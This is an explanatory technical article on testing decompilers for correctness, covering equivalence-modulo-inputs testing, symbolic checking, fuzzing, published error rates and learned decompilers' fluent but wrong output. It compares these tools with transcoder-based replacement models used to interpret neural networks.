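# Testing decompilers for correctness and measuring the faithfulness of replacement models

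## What do a decompiler and a replacement model each reproduce?

A decompiler translates compiled machine code back into a high-level language such as C. Security analysts use decompilers to read malware and commercial software whose source code they do not have. A replacement model does a similar job for a neural network. Researchers train new components to imitate the parts of the network that are hardest to read, substitute them for those parts, and study the result. The new components are sparse, meaning only a few of their units are active at a time, which makes them easier to follow.

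A decompiler reconstructs a compiled binary as source code, and a replacement model is a reconstruction of a trained network. In both cases, people read the reconstruction to draw conclusions about the original, but a reconstruction can be readable and still be wrong.

### From source code to binary and back

A compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor executes. Much of what a programmer writes is for human readers. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* that a program can run without variable names, types, comments or tidy control structures, so compilers discard or simplify them to make the program smaller and faster.

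Their example is a short C function called `cbor_encoder_init`. It fills in a struct, a record with named fields, that describes a buffer in memory. The compiler gives each field a fixed distance in bytes from the start of the record: 0 for `ptr`, 8 for `end`, 16 for `added` and 24 for `flags`. After that the field names have no further use, and the machine code only stores values at those distances. A decompiler has nothing else to work from:

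| Source code | Decompiled code |
|---|---|
| `encoder->ptr = buffer` | `*((_QWORD *) a1) = a2` |
| `encoder->end = buffer + size` | `*((_QWORD *) (a1 + 8)) = a3 + a2` |
| `encoder->added = 0` | `*((_QWORD *) (a1 + 16)) = 0LL` |
| `encoder->flags = flags` | `*((_DWORD *) (a1 + 24)) = a4` |

Here `a1` to `a4` are the function's four arguments, and `_QWORD` and `_DWORD` mark quantities of eight and four bytes. The decompiled code preserves the arithmetic but no longer shows that the first two values are the start and end of a buffer. It also returns `a1`, although the original function returns nothing. Dramko and colleagues classify this kind of difference as a correctness issue because it changes the code's meaning. They distinguish it from readability issues, which leave the meaning intact but hard to understand.

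This function kept its name, but many binaries ship without symbols, the table of names that a compiler can leave in the file. The decompiler then assigns its own labels. *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on finding known vulnerabilities in binaries, gives the examples `FUN_0013a1f0` and `param_1`. A compiler may also copy the body of one function into another that calls it, so that one function in the binary holds code from several in the source.

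In *BIN2WRONG*, Yang and Nagy divide the work of nearly all current decompilers into four stages. Control-flow recovery turns raw bytes into instructions, groups the instructions into blocks and functions, and builds a graph of which blocks can follow each block. Control-flow analysis searches that graph for patterns corresponding to loops, branches and switch statements. Data-flow analysis follows values through the program to identify arguments, variables and their types. Code generation writes C from the results of the earlier stages. The documentation of Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, splits the same work into fifteen steps. An early step translates the machine instructions into an intermediate language called p-code, and one near the end chooses variable names.

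No algorithm solves the first three stages for every possible program, so the output will rarely look like the source. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives an example of how control structure changes. The original C function searches for two factors of a number in an endless `while` loop and exits with a `break`. Ghidra's version is correct but noticeably harder to read, with a different kind of loop and a `goto` to a numbered label in place of the `break`.

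The decompiler Ghidra derives its output by fixed rules. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, trace the staged design of such tools to the 1990s and date modern learned decompilers to 2018. A learned decompiler is a model trained on pairs of compiled code and source code to predict what the programmer probably wrote, including plausible names.

### The parts of a transformer

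Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector they received. If $h$ is the vector on entry to a layer, then

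$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every component only adds to it, so its value at any depth is the initial vector plus the outputs of all the components so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this additive structure as one reason transformers are suited to mechanistic analysis. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

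Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point, the attention pattern, and brings in information from them in proportion. The MLP layer handles each position separately. It multiplies its input $x$ by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

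$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each entry in the middle is the activation of one neuron.

Some neurons respond to a single recognisable concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features instead of reading individual neurons. Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly as any representation inside the model that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. In practice, a feature is usually a direction in activation space.

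The case against interpreting neurons has weakened recently. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as the learned features meant to improve on it. Unrelated concepts mix in the neuron's weaker activations.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse network that researchers train to predict the output of one MLP layer from that layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked the idea out. Their transcoder has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which turns those activations into a predicted output $\hat{y}$:

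$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The form is the same as that of the MLP layer itself, with far more units in the middle. What keeps most of them silent on any given token is the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the layer's true output and the prediction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse fit.

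Dunefsky and colleagues examined a feature in the first MLP layer of the small language model GPT-2 that responded most to tokens such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of European and mainly Polish surnames. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input.

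A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the design to the whole depth of the network. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, the activations at layer $\ell$ and the reconstructed output there are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

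where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The two losses are now sums over all $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

The tanh function levels off, so the penalty rises little when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger, and the total comes close to a count of active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon the function levels off. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vectors because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoder to match, without changing anything else.

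With a separate transcoder for each layer, information that persists through the network needs a new feature at every layer, whereas a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent it once. But a CLT needs a decoder matrix for every pair of an earlier and a later layer. Barez and colleagues put the training time for a set of CLTs for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, at about 3,844 hours on an H100 processor.

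### Assembling the replacement model

The replacement model is the original network with its MLP layers replaced by transcoders. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), attention in each layer works as before. The encoder computes feature activations from the residual stream, and the decoders add up the contributions of all features from the first layer through the current one. That sum goes into the residual stream in place of the MLP output.

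Ameisen and colleagues point out that errors can compound in the replacement model. They trained the CLT on activations from the original network, but when the replacement model runs, every layer after the first receives input that earlier reconstructions have distorted. With their largest CLT for an 18-layer test model, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the prompts they tried.

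To study a single prompt closely, researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors (the numbers a transformer uses to rescale the residual stream between steps), and hold both fixed. They also record the error $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ at every layer and token position and add it back as a constant. The local replacement model then reproduces all the original's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt.

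The match is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the CLT is any good. Even a very poor CLT would match, because large error terms would make up the difference. The benefit is that, with attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds, so the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph, in which error nodes stand for whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct.

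### The correspondence and its limits

The comparison with software is older than replacement models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah described studying a network's internals as reverse engineering and matched the parts of a running program to the parts of a network. The first four rows of the table below follow that note, and the last two extend the comparison to reconstructions and their tests.

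| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |
| Decompiled code | Replacement model |
| Recompiling the code and running it | Splicing the transcoders in and running the network |

The last row shows a real similarity in procedure. Shypula and colleagues recompile a decompiled function, link it to a program that supplies test inputs, and compare its outputs and side effects with those of the original function. Dunefsky and colleagues measure a language model's prediction error on a large body of text, replace one MLP layer with a transcoder, and measure the error again. They score the transcoder by how much the error rises.

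The comparison is weaker in other respects. Researchers can compare a decompiler's output with the source program that someone wrote, as Dramko and colleagues do for all four decompilers in their study. A trained network has no such source program because training set its parameters directly. A feature label such as "Polish surnames" is a researcher's description, with no original name to check it against. Olah prefers to define features as whichever independent units a network's representation can be broken into, but he acknowledges that this definition is fuzzy. The units found can also depend on the random starting point of training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders trained from different starting points, the features that closely matched single neurons tended to recur, while the rest varied more.

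Outputs differ in kind too. Armengol-Estapé, Woodruff and colleagues (2023), in *SLaDe*, a paper on a learned decompiler, define a correct translation as one whose meaning is identical to that of the assembly code. No algorithm can decide this in general, so they settle for a finite set of inputs $\mathcal{F}$ and require that

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{F}: \; s(x) \equiv c(x),$$

where $s$ is the original and $c$ the decompiled program. On each input the answer is yes or no. A language model's output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a reconstruction that assigns 61% to a word where the original assigns 64% is neither right nor wrong until somebody says how close is close enough.

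The two tools are also built to different standards. Developers of rule-based decompilers aim for exact equivalence and treat any difference in behaviour as a bug. Abusabha and Hwang describe a stricter standard used in Decompetition, which counts a decompilation as perfect when the recovered source compiles to the same bytes as the original. A transcoder is trained with a loss that trades accuracy for sparsity, so some error is part of the design. Learned decompilers fall in between, because training only makes their predictions more probable, but the program they write still passes or fails each test.

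A replacement model is also only a partial reconstruction. Decompiled code contains none of the original's machine code, but a replacement model keeps the original's attention modules, so some of its agreement with the original comes from these shared modules.

Behavioural fidelity is how closely a reconstruction's outputs match the original's. Mechanistic faithfulness, a term from Ameisen and colleagues, is how closely the steps that produce those outputs match. They test it by disturbing the same features in both models and comparing what changes. A local replacement model has perfect behavioural fidelity on the one prompt it was built for, but its features may still interact in ways that have no counterpart in the original network.

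## How are decompilers tested, and how often are they wrong?

The usual way to test a decompiler is differential testing, which means recompiling the decompiled code, running it on the same inputs as the original program, and comparing the outputs. If they differ, the decompiler has almost certainly changed what the program does. Gorzynski and Donaldson, in *FuzzFlesh* (2025), call such a change a misdecompilation and consider it more serious than a crash, because nothing warns the user that the code is wrong.

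Published failure rates for rule-based decompilers range from about 1% to 70%. The range is this wide because some decompilers are much worse than others and because the studies count different things.

### Equivalence modulo inputs

Le, Afshari and Su introduced the term equivalence modulo inputs (EMI) in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014) to describe two programs that agree on a chosen set of inputs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues settle for this standard in *SLaDe*, although programs that meet it may still differ on other inputs.

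Le and colleagues used EMI to easily generate many test programs for finding compiler bugs. Their tool, Orion, runs a program on the chosen inputs, records which lines execute, and deletes some of the lines that did not. Because the deleted lines never ran, the shortened program must still give the same outputs on those inputs. Orion compiles both versions with the same compiler and runs them on the same inputs. Any difference in output means the compiler has a bug.

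One of their test programs fills three small records with numbers and then checks every field, calling `abort` if a value is wrong. All the values are right, so the `abort` calls never run, and Orion deleted several of them. The compiler Clang had handled the full program correctly but miscompiled the shortened one. The function containing the checks was now small enough for Clang to copy into the code that called it, which caused two incompatible optimisations to interact. Le and colleagues reported 147 confirmed bugs in eleven months in GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang. Su reports in *EMI Testing* that the total had passed 1,000 after three years.

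In *The Strengths and Behavioral Quirks of Java Bytecode Decompilers*, Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to decompilers, as far as they knew for the first time. They skipped the deletion step and compared the original program with its decompiled version, using inputs from tests that the original's developers had already written.

A bug in Ghidra, which Zou, Khan and colleagues, in *D-Helix*, describe, shows how the comparison works. The original program contains this condition:

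`((1LL << (code & 0x3f)) & 0x1000000000000) != 0`

It takes the number 1, shifts it left by `code` places (at most 63), and checks whether it has landed on bit 48. `1LL` is a 64-bit number, so it has a bit 48. Ghidra wrote a plain `1`, which is normally a 32-bit number and has none. A test would go as follows:

1. Decompile the binary with Ghidra.
2. Compile Ghidra's C code into a new binary.
3. Run both binaries with `code` set to 1, 2 and 48.
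4. Compare the results.

| `code` | Original | Recompiled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | false |
| 48 | true | false |

The programs are equivalent modulo inputs 1 and 2, meaning they produce the same output on both. Only input 48 exposes the bug, so how much a passed test shows depends on which inputs were tested.

### Code that does not compile

The second step often fails. Ghidra's output contains types such as `int7` that do not exist in C, and it sometimes leaves out function declarations. These problems do not stop someone from reading the code, so Gorzynski and Donaldson do not count them as bugs. But code that does not compile cannot go through the remaining steps.

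Estimates of how much decompiled code can be recompiled vary widely. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports that Cao and colleagues (2024) could recompile 30–50% of the output of Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler, but under 6% of the output of other decompilers. When Zou and colleagues compiled each function separately, 24.9% of Ghidra's functions compiled unchanged, and 72.4% compiled after their tool repaired undefined variables and mismatched types. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on patching binaries by editing their decompiled code, reports 84.1% for Hex-Rays and 49.4% for Ghidra after its own repairs. Yang and Nagy raised the average for seven decompilers from 11.6% to 47.8%. Much of the spread probably comes from how much each study repaired the code and whether it compiled single functions or whole programs.

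Repairs can also introduce errors. The tool that Zou and colleagues built gives an undefined variable a default type and value, which may differ from the original's. A bigger worry is that functions that still fail to compile after repair are never tested. The two most common reasons for these failures were wrongly recovered types and wrongly recovered data structures. The same two faults account for most of the errors that Zou and colleagues found in the Ghidra functions that did compile. The excluded functions are therefore probably worse than the tested ones, and the measured error rates are probably too low.

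### How often real code comes back wrong

The Java study remains useful because it separates code that fails to compile from code that compiles but behaves incorrectly. Java compilers produce bytecode, which consists of instructions for a virtual machine, and bytecode is easier to decompile than machine code. Harrand and colleagues took 14 open-source projects with 2,041 classes and 25,019 tests, compiled them with two Java compilers, and ran eight decompilers on the resulting class files. When a decompiled class recompiled, they ran the project's tests on it.

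| Decompiler | Recompiled | Passed the tests | Compiled but failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procyon | 84% | 78% | 33 class files |
| CFR | 79% | 71% | 22 |
| Fernflower | 68% | 60% | 21 |
| JADX | 70% | 59% | 78 |
| JD-Core | 69% | 57% | 82 |
| Jode | 65% | 48% | 142 |
| Dava | 44% | 32% | 36 |
| Krakatau | 44% | 30% | 97 |

The first column of percentages covers all the class files. The last two columns cover only the 2,397 that the tests exercise.

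Even the best decompiler, Procyon, failed on 528 of the tested class files (22%). In 495 of those cases the output did not compile, which a user would notice at once. The other 33 compiled but behaved differently from the original, which Harrand and colleagues call deceptive decompilation. Those 33 are 1.4% of the tested class files and 1.7% of those that compiled. For Jode, about 11% of the class files that compiled behaved differently. Some of Procyon's 33 may have contained a visible warning, because when Procyon or CFR cannot decompile a method, it may replace the body with a statement that raises an error and a comment explaining the problem. The class then compiles but fails its tests.

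Some passes are also stronger evidence of correctness than others. Of the 1,713 class files that CFR handled correctly, 1,114 compiled back to the original bytecode, apart from the order of a table of constants, so tests add no evidence for those files. For the other 599, the tests are the only evidence.

Combining decompilers raised the pass rate but also produced more silent errors. Harrand and colleagues wrote a simple program that tried one decompiler after another until the output compiled. Its pass rate was 91%, against 78% for Procyon alone, but it produced 45 deceptive results instead of 33. Because it checked only that the output compiled, it kept Procyon's mistakes and added some from the other decompilers. For 157 of the class files, no decompiler in the study produced correct output.

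Zou and colleagues report the largest set of figures for C that covers real software and has clear denominators. Their framework, D-Helix, needs no test inputs because it uses symbolic execution, which runs a function on symbols instead of concrete values and produces a formula for what the function returns. D-Helix derives one formula from the original code and another from the recompiled code, then uses a constraint solver to check whether any argument makes them differ. In their example, one function checks whether `a` equals 7 or 15, and the other checks whether `a & 0xf7` equals 7. The solver finds no value of `a` for which the two functions return different results. This comes closer to proof than testing does, although D-Helix simplifies how it handles loops, memory and calls to other functions.

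Zou and colleagues applied D-Helix to Ghidra and angr, an open-source decompiler, using 2,004 binaries and object files from projects such as FFmpeg, curl and OpenSSL. They report 4,515 incorrectly decompiled functions out of about 93,000, which would be 4.9%. But that total counts both decompilers' output for the same software, and it includes about 40,000 functions that D-Helix failed to compare.

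| | Ghidra | angr |
|---|---|---|
| Functions decompiled | about 55,400 | about 37,600 |
| Recompiled after repair | 40,129 | 16,910 |
| Fully analysed | 36,628 | 15,877 |
| Flagged as wrong | 443 | 4,071 |
| Flagged, as a share of those analysed | 1.2% | 25.6% |

(The flagged functions add up to 4,514, one fewer than the reported total.) The pooled rate of 4.9% does not reflect the error rate of either decompiler. It has also misled later readers. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* attributes all 4,515 errors to Ghidra, about ten times Ghidra's actual number.

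The 1.2% for Ghidra is more likely too low than too high. D-Helix compares only return values, so it can miss a function that returns the right number but writes the wrong data to memory. It does not support floating-point arithmetic. It also treats the decompiler's own intermediate code as the original, so it misses any mistake made in translating machine instructions into that code. False alarms seem to be a smaller problem. Zou and colleagues checked 200 functions by hand for each decompiler and found an average F1 score of around 97%, which reflects both false alarms and missed errors.

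The figure for angr looks worse than it would be in practice, because many of the flagged errors are easy to spot. In a random sample of 500 flagged functions, 30.2% had a name and arguments but no body. Both decompilers have also changed since the tests, which used Ghidra 10.0. Ghidra's developers had already fixed several of the bugs by the time the paper came out.

### Searching for bugs with generated programs

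Fuzzers, which generate large numbers of random test cases, find unusual bugs faster than tests on real software, which contains a lot of ordinary code. In 2020 Zhibo Liu and Shuai Wang used a fuzzer called DecFuzzer to test the open-source C decompilers Ghidra and RetDec and the commercial ones IDA Pro and JEB3. DecFuzzer takes random C programs from a generator called Csmith, decompiles and recompiles them, makes EMI (equivalence modulo inputs) variants of those that pass, and compares the outputs. Liu and Wang found 1,423 inputs that triggered errors and, after extensive manual work, identified 13 bugs in the two open-source decompilers.

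Liu and Wang nevertheless argued that academic researchers were too pessimistic about modern decompilers, whose developers clearly cared about correct behaviour and were making progress. Researchers seldom used the C code that decompilers produced and preferred intermediate representations, because they doubted that the C code was correct. Liu and Wang added that problems with recovering types and handling optimisation were more serious than the literature suggested.

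DecFuzzer tests decompilers on a narrow set of programs, which it compiles for x86 processors with optimisation turned off. The programs have one function besides `main` and lack features that are common in real C programs. They contain no arrays, structs, unions or pointers and, according to Yang and Nagy, no switch statements, text strings or floating-point constants.

Cao and colleagues reached a much less favourable result in 2024. They also used generated programs. According to Abusabha and Hwang, Cao's team compared symbolic representations of the original and decompiled code, so they could include output that did not compile. Hex-Rays was accurate only about 55% of the time at almost every optimisation level. An error rate of 45% on random programs does not carry over to ordinary software, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the pessimists were wrong. In a larger study,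 Sirlanci and colleagues analysed more than a million outputs of major decompilers and, according to *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026), found numerous errors of meaning even in code with correct syntax. The code released for their study, OSUSecLab's *An Empirical Study of C Decompilers* (2025), includes binaries from GCC and Clang at seven optimisation levels.

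Gorzynski and Donaldson focused on control flow, the order in which a program's blocks of instructions run. Their tool, FuzzFlesh, generates a random graph of blocks, chooses a path through it, and writes a program that has to follow that path and record every block it visits. In one test, the path went straight from block A to block C, but the program recompiled from the output of CFR, a Java decompiler, visited A, B and C.

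Gorzynski and Donaldson tested five decompilers and found 12 new bugs. Six were misdecompilations, and in the other six the decompiler rejected a program it probably should have handled. They found no bugs in ILSpy, which decompiles C#. The .NET code it reads is fairly high-level, and ILSpy does not seem to try to remove `goto` statements, so it does less of the restructuring that can introduce errors. Its output is often long and consists mainly of `goto`s.

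Yang and Nagy's fuzzer, Bin2Wrong, varies the compiler as well as the program. Each test case consists of C source code and 2,048 bytes of settings. The first byte selects one of six compilers, and the rest switch its optimisation options on or off. There are 5,183 options in total, and the compilers produce files for Linux, Windows and macOS. The original and recompiled programs each compute checksums from their global variables, and a mismatch counts as an error.

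Gorzynski and Donaldson found 48 new bugs in seven decompilers. The developers of five of the decompilers confirmed all 30 bugs in their tools. The other 18 were in RetDec and Relyze, whose developers did not reply. DecFuzzer found no bugs in the same trial, likely in part because its programs are restricted. Its age may also have contributed, since none of its programs would recompile with the latest version of the Ghidra plugin it relies on.

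Only four of the 48 bugs depended on particular compiler optimisation options, so most would have appeared in unoptimised code too. Liu and Wang probably missed more bugs by leaving out common parts of the C language than by turning optimisation off.

A test can also miss errors that don't affect what it compares. D-Helix can check little in a function that returns nothing, and FuzzFlesh will usually miss arithmetic mistakes that don't change the execution path. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) describes a more detailed comparison, which traces the original and recompiled binaries as they run and looks for differences in registers and in input and output. It can therefore cover functions whose only effect is elsewhere in the program.

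### Kinds of error

Yang and Nagy reviewed 64 publicly reported errors and sorted them into four groups: data expressions, control structures, data objects (with their types and values), and problems specific to a compiler or file format. The examples in the table come from their paper, from Zou and colleagues, and from Gorzynski and Donaldson.

| Kind of error | Original | Decompiled code | Decompiler |
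|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | A floating-point comparison | Operands swapped, so the branch runs under the wrong conditions | Ghidra |
| Branch | A condition with code under it | The code under the condition is missing | RetDec |
| Switch statement | Five entries in the jump table | Four cases | Ghidra |
| Literal value | `x < 128` | `x < -128` | Ghidra |
| Type | `double v0 = 1.0` | `int64_t v1 = 0x3FF0000000000000` | angr, Binary Ninja, Reko |
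| Data structure | Field at offset `0x6` | Field at offset `0x12` | Ghidra, angr |
| Function arguments | `func(x, y, z)` | `func(z, y, x)` on Linux and macOS files | Reko |
| Compiler-specific | The string `"AB"`, compiled with Tiny C | A memory address in place of the string | Reko |

Of the 48 bugs that Yang and Nagy themselves found, 33 involved data objects, 10 involved expressions and 5 involved control structures. The most consequential was a control error in Binary Ninja, a commercial decompiler, which turned a switch statement into a series of separate `if` statements. In the original program, the case for 0 set a variable to 5 and then left the switch. The decompiled version set the variable to 5 but then went on to a later check for values above 2 and ran the default code as well. The developers rated the bug as high severity and overhauled how the decompiler reconstructs control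 flow.

Many errors come from attempts to make code easier to read. Zou and colleagues counted 151 heuristic rules in Ghidra and traced the change from 128 to −128 through several of them. Ghidra starts with the condition `128 <= x`. One rule rewrites it as the equivalent `127 < x`. Another shortens 127 to a signed 8-bit number, since it fits. A later step, meant to improve readability, reverses the condition, which requires 128 again. The largest signed 8-bit number is 127, so 128 wraps around to −128. Disabling either of the first two rules removes the error.

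JADX made a simpler mistake of the same sort in the Java study. The method `setServer` had a parameter named `server` and used a field named `Bukkit.server`. JADX shortened the field's name to `server`, which refers to the parameter inside that method. The decompiled code looks natural but never sets the field, and all 11 tests that covered this code failed.

### Bugs, functions and programs

These studies report three kinds of number. The first is a count of bugs, meaning separate faults in the decompiler's code. This count isn't divided by the amount of code tested, and it depends on how long researchers search and which programs they use. Yang and Nagy found 11 bugs in Binary Ninja and 2 in Rev.Ng, but this does not show that Binary Ninja gets more code wrong. Counting the inputs that trigger errors is no better, because a fuzzer can hit the same bug hundreds of times. In one experiment,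 Liu and Wang found 1,423 such inputs but only 13 bugs.

The share of wrong functions takes into account how often real code triggers each bug. Zou and colleagues found that one bug in how Ghidra recovers data structures affected 130 functions, while three bugs in its handling of literal values affected six functions in total. Someone reading Ghidra's output would meet the data structure error about twenty times as often as the literal value errors, even though there are three times as many literal value bugs.

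The share of failing programs is usually higher again, because one wrong function can be enough to break a program. If a fraction $p$ of functions is wrong and errors are independent, a program with $n$ functions contains at least one wrong function with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At Ghidra's error rate of 1.2% per function, a program of 50 functions would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one wrong function if errors were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because a bug that affects one function is likely to affect similar functions in the same project. A program can also contain a wrong function and still pass its tests if they never call that function. Harrand and colleagues counted class files, which are between functions and programs in size, since a class usually contains several methods but is only part of a program.

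The relevant error rate depends on how the decompiled code will be used. An analyst reading one function to decide whether it contains a vulnerability needs the share of functions that their decompiler gets wrong, preferably excluding obvious failures. Someone who wants to rebuild and run a whole program from decompiled code needs the share of programs that fail, which may be high even if the decompiler gets 99% of functions right.

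## How often do learned decompilers write fluent but wrong code?

Learned decompilers often write code that compiles and reads well but behaves differently from the original. In recent studies, the share of compiled functions that failed testing ranged from about 7% for the most cautious systems to more than 60% for the weakest. Rule-based decompilers usually had a lower failure rate on the same tests.

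### Predicting the source

Shypula and colleagues made training pairs for Decaf, their learned decompiler, from C functions in ExeBench, a collection drawn from open-source projects. They compiled the functions with and without optimisation and ran Ghidra on the results. This gave them about 1.3 million pairs of Ghidra output and original source from binaries with symbols, and about as many from stripped binaries. They used these pairs to train a 22-billion-parameter language model, starting from LLM4Decompile, an earlier learned decompiler.

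LLM4Decompile uses the standard training loss for language models. For a source text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token the programmer actually wrote, based on the compiled code and the source tokens before it. The loss falls as these probabilities rise. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, point out that this rewards resemblance to the source text and never measures what the code does.

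Early learned decompilers took assembly code as input. Abusabha and Hwang describe a 2018 system by Katz and colleagues that translated short snippets of assembly into C and made more errors on longer sequences. Most recent systems refine the output of a rule-based decompiler, which is shorter than assembly and already contains the results of that decompiler's analysis.

A learned decompiler can recover source details that rules cannot, because different source programs often compile to the same machine code. For example, a function that writes two integers next to each other in memory may be filling an array or a record with two fields. *CoDe-R* (2026) notes that the assembly alone does not show which source is right. A model can guess from the surrounding code, and it can guess names and comments the same way.

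These guesses also make errors harder to notice. When Ghidra or Hex-Rays can't determine something, it leaves a placeholder such as `undefined4` or a raw offset such as `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`. To turn that offset into ordinary C, a model has to supply a field name and a type that the binary doesn't contain. Liu and colleagues looked for fields, types and called functions that appeared in neither the model's input nor the original source. Among compiled functions from real GitHub projects, 53% of those with such an addition behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without. Models may both invent more and make more errors on difficult functions, but the gap remained when they compared functions of similar length.

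### A readable function with a missing condition

The factor-finding function from *Decaf* shows what such an error looks like. Ghidra decompiled this function correctly, but with a `goto`. Given a number, the original tries 1, 2, 3 and so on as the first factor `x`, and computes `y` by integer division. It stops when `x` is at least as large as `y` and `x * y` equals the number. If it finds no such pair, it returns the number and 1.

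LLM4Decompile's version is a tidy `for` loop with short variable names. It stops as soon as the first factor is at least as large as the second and never checks their product. Working through both versions by hand gives these results:

| Input | Original | LLM4Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 12 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |
| 10 | 5 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| 7 | 7 and 1 | 3 and 2 |

The code looks finished, and a reader without the original would probably think it splits a number into two roughly equal parts.

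Decaf's preferred version computes the right numbers, but it names the function `get_shape` and stores the results as the `cols` and `rows` of an image. The original function stores them in a plain array and has nothing to do with images. Running the code would not reveal this mistake.

### Text similarity, recompilation and re-executability

The oldest way to score a learned decompiler is to compare its output with the original source as text. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. CodeBLEU counts the token sequences the two share and compares their structure and data flow.

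Similarity scores can be high for code that is wrong. In *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers*, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2025) describe a function that goes through a list and returns the highest match score. The model's version uses one variable, `match`, for both the current score and the best so far. Its test is therefore `if (match > match)`, which is never true, and the function returns the score of the last item. This version scores 0.595 on CodeBLEU and 0.905 on CodeBERTScore, which compares code using a language model. Neither score is a proportion, so both are hard to interpret.

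Text similarity also gives correct code a low score when it looks different from the source. The next table shows results from Shypula and colleagues on optimised, stripped ExeBench functions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| System | Edit distance (lower is closer) | Compiled | Passed the tests | Failed, as a share of those compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 70.7% | 39.5% | 34.2% | 13% |
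| Ghidra, declarations restored | 70.7% | 92.8% | 80.3% | 13% |
| LLM4Decompile | 61.2% | 43.1% | 24.0% | 44% |
| Idioms | 62.2% | 60.5% | 26.0% | 57% |
| Decaf, one attempt | 59.2% | 95.4% | 59.1% | 38% |
| Decaf, chosen from 32 attempts | 55.5% | 99.8% | 83.9% | 16% |

Every learned decompiler beats Ghidra on edit distance, but Ghidra passes more tests than any of them except Decaf with 32 attempts, if someone restores the missing declarations.

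Recompilation, the second measure, catches broken syntax and missing types but is weak evidence of correct behaviour. *DecompileBench* (Gao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini replaced a call to `xmlSAX2ErrMemory()` with one to `handle_xml_memory_error()`, a function that did not exist. The compiler issued only a warning because it was building a shared library, and the program failed when it ran.

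A function can also compile on its own but have the wrong parameters, so other code can't call it properly. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, therefore add a stricter measure that requires the function to compile together with code that calls it. They found that models were better at writing code that compiles than at recovering the right parameters.

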